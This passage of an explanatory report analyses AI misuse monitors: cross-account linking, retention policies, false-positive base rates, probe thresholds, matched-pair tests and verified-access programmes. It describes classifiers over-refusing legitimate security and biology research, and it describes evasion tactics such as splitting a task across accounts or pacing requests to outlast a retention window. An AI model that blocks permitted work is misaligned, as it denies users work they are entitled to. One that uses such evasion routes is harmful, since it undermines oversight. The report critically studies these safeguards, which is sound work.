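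Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 10 to 1, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. A second monitor, which read one transcript at a time, caught 75% at a false positive rate of 2.72%. When the ratio was 100 to 1, the first monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the second caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%.

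Linking therefore helps, but these false positive rates would be too high for a system that refuses requests. In traffic with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusing about 400 harmless conversations. Misuse is probably a much smaller share of real traffic, and the researchers found that the advantage of linking shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

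They call monitors that read a single transcript "structurally blind" to misuse that is visible only across accounts. Such a monitor can't detect how the parts are connected, but it may still flag one of them as suspicious, which is how the ordinary monitor caught more than half of the attacks.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system, with access to its scores and clusters. They found that changes in vocabulary could split one operation across neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several related clusters for each request. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts of a task can still complete some of it.

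A harm probe could replace the language model in the first step, which has to run on every request. The researchers didn't test this, so it isn't clear whether a probe's scores for isolated parts would be informative enough.

### Retaining data to link requests

To link requests, a provider has to keep some data from each one. Many companies in regulated industries wanted zero data retention, under which the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Anthropic completed an internal report in March 2026 on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. Starting with Claude Fable 5, it required 30 days of retention for its most capable models.

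Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that analysing each interaction and deleting it immediately isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts. For example, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that when credentials are stolen, the thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time, and only a change in the account's behaviour over time reveals the theft.

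Many customers accepted this reasoning but still couldn't let Anthropic store their data. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for patterns across requests, and no Anthropic employee reads the conversations. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

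When the system detects a pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the record contains information such as the category of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the customer's staff can't directly read the encrypted safety records, so the team presumably needs its own logs for the review.

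This arrangement reduces the conflict between privacy and detection but doesn't remove it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, and an attacker can exploit any limit by working slowly. If the window is 30 days and the attacker sends one of the twenty weakly suspicious requests every ten days, the window would contain about three of them at a time. The odds of misuse would then rise about 3.4-fold instead of 3,300-fold, although the task would take the attacker more than six months.

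Separate storage could also make it harder to link customers. If an attacker uses credentials stolen from two companies, each company's storage holds only part of the evidence. Abdullahi says Anthropic receives monitoring metadata. That might be enough to connect the two cases, but Anthropic can't compare the text. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment.

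Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform, the system covers requests through the main programming interface but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or Claude Managed Agents sessions. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't give a detection rate or false positive rate for the system, or say whether the monitoring uses probes.

A provider could keep even less data by storing only a probe's score for each request, which would be enough to calculate a running total for an account. But nobody could tell from the scores alone that two ordinary requests were parts of one harmful task, or check whether an alarm was false.

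## Thresholds and false positives for dual-use users

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful misuse, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In 10 million exchanges, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. In general:

share of flags that are correct = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would increase it to 8.7%. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

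When misuse is rare, most flags can be false positives even if a classifier flags little traffic. Anthropic's cascade flagged only 0.05% of traffic in its shadow deployment. If one exchange in 100,000 was harmful, at most one in 50 of those flags was correct.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless security requests. At those rates, a web developer who sends 50 requests a day would trigger a false alarm about every three days, while a security analyst who sends as many would trigger three or four a day. The analyst's real rate would probably be lower, because experts had picked the security requests for their resemblance to attacks. The 6.7% figure is also imprecise. It is consistent with 10 flags out of 149 requests, so the true rate for such requests could be about 4% to 12%.

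### How the remedy changes the acceptable rate

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what the provider does with a flag. Let B be the benefit of applying a remedy to a harmful exchange, and C the cost of applying it to a harmless one. Acting on every flag is worthwhile if the total benefit exceeds the total cost:

πD × B > (1 − π)F × C

The ratio R = B/C is therefore the most false alarms a provider should accept for each correct flag. The highest acceptable false positive rate is R × πD / (1 − π). The table uses the same π and D as before, but the values of R are invented.

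| Remedy | Cost to a harmless user | R | Highest acceptable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | some loss of privacy | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Escalate to a second classifier | usually none | 1,000 | 0.95% |
| Restrict the user to a weaker model | a worse answer | 100 | 0.095% |
| Block the response | no answer | 10 | 0.0095% |
| Ban the account | loss of access and of work in progress | 0.1 | 0.000095% |

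The monitor in the example produces about 105 false alarms per correct flag. By these values, it's accurate enough for logging or escalation, slightly too inaccurate for restriction, and far too inaccurate to block or ban anyone by itself.

The values of R are judgements about harm, and people can reasonably disagree about them by a factor of a thousand. If a single correct flag might prevent a biological attack, a provider could justify blocking many harmless questions. Anthropic makes this argument for its strict biology safeguards. The argument is weaker for misuse that would do limited damage, such as writing one phishing email.

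Restrictions do more harm when users can't see them. Someone who unknowingly gets a worse answer may rely on it, and can't report the mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to make Claude Fable 5's restrictions on frontier language model development visible, and that a spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The spokesperson also warned that users might get more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. That case concerned AI researchers, but a biologist would find a hidden restriction just as hard to notice.

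### Google's error weights

Google's rule for choosing a threshold puts numbers on these judgements. Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. Their published test errors match this formula:

weighted error = (50 × F_ordinary + 5 × M + 2 × F_security) / 57

M is the miss rate, and each of the three rates is averaged over its kind of test set. A probe that flagged 25 more of every 100 harmless security questions and one fewer of every 100 ordinary requests would have the same error by this measure. The researchers explain that "occasionally classifying hard negatives as malicious is acceptable".

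The weights apply to rates, so how much a single false alarm counts depends on how common each kind of request is. If there is one security question for every 25 ordinary requests, a false alarm on either kind counts the same. If security questions are rarer, each false alarm on one counts for more. The rule therefore doesn't necessarily treat a security analyst's blocked request as less important than anyone else's, but it does allow false alarms to fall repeatedly on the same small group.

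The same reasoning shows how many false alarms count as much as one missed attack. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million requests include 100 attacks. Each percentage point of the miss rate is then one attack, while each percentage point of the false-alarm rate is about 100,000 harmless requests. Because the formula gives the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. That may be sensible if a flag only triggers another check, but it is much harder to defend if the system blocks the request.

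When the researchers set the threshold, the weight of 2 has no effect at all. They choose it on validation data, which contains only ordinary requests and short attacks, so the rule reduces to:

(50 × F_ordinary + 5 × M) / 55

The probes were trained on harmless security questions, which should lower the scores those questions receive, but the threshold was chosen on other data, without regard to how many of them it would still flag. A threshold that flagged all of them would get the same validation error as one that flagged none, if the other two rates were equal.

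Different weights also change which classifier has the lowest error. The second column below gives the error under Google's main weighting. The third gives the error when misses are weighted 1 instead of 5, after the researchers reset the probes' thresholds. The last gives the error calculated from the published rates at the original thresholds, with both kinds of false alarm weighted 50.

| Classifier | Main weighting | Misses weighted 1 | False alarms weighted equally |
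|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% | 5.7% |
| AlphaEvolve, final program | 2.53% | 0.96% | 4.1% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% | 5.6% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.94% | 5.0% |

Flash ranks first of these five under the main weighting and last under the other two. In the researchers' full list, giving misses less weight moves Flash from first to eighth and the selected probe from sixth to second. This is partly because Flash returns only a verdict, so its error rates stay the same when the weights change, whereas a developer can adjust a probe's threshold. Flash also flags 14% of harmless security questions, which adds little to its error at a weight of 2 but accounts for most of it at a weight of 50.

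With the stricter threshold, the selected probe would flag 2.0% of security professionals' harmless questions instead of 6.7%, and 0.2% of ordinary coding requests instead of 0.7%. But it would miss 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 39% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26%. Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were so high. That choice is defensible, but the probe flags more harmless questions from security professionals as a result.

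### Matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests

Schwarz's topic-matched requests also show how setting a probe's threshold on easier data affects legitimate users. Language models drafted pairs of requests that share a topic and have similar phrasing but differ in the requested action, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. An invented example is "Write a fake login notice that gets bank customers to enter their passwords" and "Write a notice that teaches bank customers to spot a fake login page". The main test used 70 pairs, and three further sets contained another 380.

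The probes learned from much easier examples, 100 openly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. For each request, Schwarz took the highest value that each number in the activation reached at any token, which gives one vector z. The probe's score is:

s = v · z

The direction v is the average z for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, scaled to length 1. Schwarz used another 100 requests of each kind to choose the layer, then set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful requests' scores so that the probe would catch about 95% of similar harmful requests. Schwarz made no further changes before the tests on matched pairs.

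| Monitored model | AUROC, easy test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful requests detected | Legitimate partners blocked | XSTest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
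| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

At thresholds that caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests paired with them. A developer who measured false positives only on XSTest would wrongly conclude that the probes almost never block legitimate users, because XSTest covers innocent uses of words such as "kill", whereas a malware analyst's question really is about malware.

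The probes still held some information about harm, since the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a single threshold has to work across all pairs. Suppose one pair scores 9 (harmful) and 7 (harmless), and another scores 6 and 4. The order is right in both pairs, but a threshold of 5 blocks one legitimate request, and a threshold of 8 misses one harmful request. No threshold gets all four right, because the score depends on the subject matter as well as the requested action.

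Choosing a better threshold helped only partly. Schwarz fitted a new threshold on some of the matched pairs and tested it on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other kinds of probe missed too many harmful requests instead of blocking too many legitimate ones. Schwarz trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same easy examples. They blocked at most 21% of the paired legitimate requests but detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression ranked the requests somewhat better than the original probes, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89, so the choice of method matters. But none of the 20 combinations of model and probe had both a high detection rate and a low false positive rate at the threshold chosen on easy data.

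Training on matched pairs largely solved the problem. In the three smaller models, probes trained on some pairs and tested on others had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995, with an average error of 4% to 11%. When applied unchanged to two of the other sets, they still had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. So the activations contain enough information to separate these requests, and a probe can learn the distinction if its training data includes it.

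What the retrained probes had learned is less clear. Classifiers that used only weighted counts of words or short strings of letters scored about 0.95 on the pairs after the same training, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 when trained on the easy data. The matched requests must therefore still differ in wording, perhaps because the legitimate ones more often contain words like "detect" or "explain". Schwarz also tested whether activations added information to these text-based classifiers. The estimated gain was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A probe trained on these pairs might still fail on a pair that avoids the usual words.

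### How far the matched-pair result extends

The strongest reason for caution is the amount and variety of training data. Production probes are trained on thousands of examples, often including hard negatives. Schwarz also trained two more elaborate probes on about 4,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, which included none of the 70 matched pairs. These probes give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot between harmless requests. With thresholds set on the same 4,000 requests, they detected 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the matched pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones.

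That is far better than 69% to 99%, but it would still be a heavy burden on a security team. On the other three sets, these probes blocked only 5% to 14% of legitimate requests, but detection fell to between 56% and 91%. Schwarz changed the data, the probe and the way of reading activations all at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone. But the improvement does show that only some probes have very high false positive rates.

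The study has several other limits. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, and no second person labelled the requests. The models and probes were small by commercial standards, and every request was one short message in English. Two of the five models were community versions altered to reduce refusals. The alterations probably don't explain the result, since the unaltered Mistral models had the same problem.

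Schwarz checked the labels with GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed on 94% of individual requests. Removing the disputed pairs changed the AUROCs by at most 0.023. However, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the phrasing of the two requests as similar in only 72% of pairs, so some pairs were less closely matched than intended. Closer matching might have made the task harder.

Schwarz's criteria for failure required both a large loss of ranking accuracy and errors that persisted with a new threshold. Only three of the five probes clearly met them, and the evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed. The broad pattern held on all four sets of pairs, but 70 requests of each kind are too few to estimate rates precisely. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the 95% confidence interval for the share of legitimate requests blocked is 56% to 79%.

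Commercial probes also produce false positives for dual-use users, but the problem appears smaller. Google's selected probe, which had harmless security questions in its training data, flagged 6.7% of such questions in testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a probe and a text classifier that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. They did not report how many more. Monitors with the same false positive rate on general conversation can therefore have different rates for scientists, which a developer can discover only by testing on scientific requests.

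### Researchers blocked by safeguards in 2026

Deployed safeguards have blocked many legitimate researchers, and some of that blocking was deliberate. The companies usually describe these safeguards as "classifiers" without saying whether they use probes, so these cases are evidence about how strict thresholds and broad policies affect legitimate users, not about probes in particular.

*Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin larger than in any earlier launch. The classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as finding security vulnerabilities, which could be for defence or attack. Anthropic justifies the margin partly as protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier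 reaches the probably harmless requests and would need a much stronger jailbreak to reach the dangerous ones. The margin also causes the classifiers to refuse reasonable requests from security professionals.

Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology requests, then loosened the safeguards in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users had complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%, with students, patients and doctors benefiting most.

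Professional researchers benefited much less. Fable 5 continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate work in these fields is hard to distinguish from misuse. Scientists have to grow a live pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

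The 85% figure covers all diverted biology requests, whether or not diverting them was a mistake, so it doesn't measure how much the false positive rate fell. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't give detection rates before and after the change.

A false positive rate can also leave out the researchers most affected by blocking. If the policy is to block all advanced virology, blocking a vaccine researcher doesn't count as an error, even though the researcher gets no answer. Changing the policy can therefore help researchers as much as improving the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model may now help people find vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore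 reflects the policy change as well as any gain in accuracy.

False positives have higher stakes when they lead to bans. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which it had banned users whose work could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users are working scientists, and the company says it can't "assert that they intended harm". It also chose not to name them. Nobody has shown publicly whether the bans were correct.

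*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case in which a biological safety classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus to make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and the user was affiliated with a military research institute. After Claude refused, the user turned to less restricted models through connections that hid their location. Anthropic also limited some suspicious accounts to older models, a milder remedy than a ban.

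Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the combination of sensitive research and attempts to conceal it led to the bans. The base rates support requiring both. In the opening example, a flag leaves the odds of misuse at 95 to 10,000. If concealment were 200 times as common among misusers as among harmless flagged users, it would raise those odds to about 2 to 1. But if scientists in unsupported countries often hide their location to get access, concealment might be only ten times as common among misusers, and the probability of misuse would be about 9%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not a ban.

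### Verified access

A provider can also verify users' identities outside the conversation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the principle as giving defenders broad access that grows with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

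Verified users can get a more permissive model as well as a looser threshold. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4, to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.4-Cyber can also analyse compiled software without the source code, which defenders need to do when they examine malware. OpenAI still prohibits verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without authorization.

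Anthropic has worked with the US government on an access programme for life scientists. Anthropic says it has enrolled the first participants, while other researchers in biology and chemistry remain limited to its less capable Opus models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners access to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

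Verification helps because it changes the base rate. Suppose misuse is ten times rarer among verified users than among everyone else. A request with the same score is then about a tenth as likely to be misuse, so the provider can raise the logit threshold by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) and still act at the same probability of misuse. With Google's selected probe, the stricter threshold would reduce the analyst's false alarms from more than three a day to about one. That is still a lot of interruptions, so a change in policy or a separately trained model may help more than a new threshold.

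The main weakness of giving verified users looser safeguards is that a provider verifies their identity and employment, not their purpose. The people Anthropic banned were working scientists, and some of them might have passed such a check. Someone who stole a verified defender's credentials would also get the looser safeguards. A provider therefore still has to monitor verified accounts, where a malicious user can do more damage because the model will help with more.

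Eligibility rules can also exclude legitimate users. Anthropic offers a separate plan for scientists only to principal investigators or their equivalents at academic and nonprofit institutions. They can then add lab members. A similar rule for access to dual-use capabilities would exclude independent security researchers, who often have no institution to vouch for them. A looser rule would admit more of them but make verification weaker evidence that a user is legitimate.

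Schwarz suggests safety systems should use authenticated evidence of a user's role and authorization directly, alongside probe scores. A high score alone shouldn't override trusted evidence that the work is legitimate, and a low score shouldn't switch off other controls such as rate limits and human review. Schwarz didn't build or test such a system.
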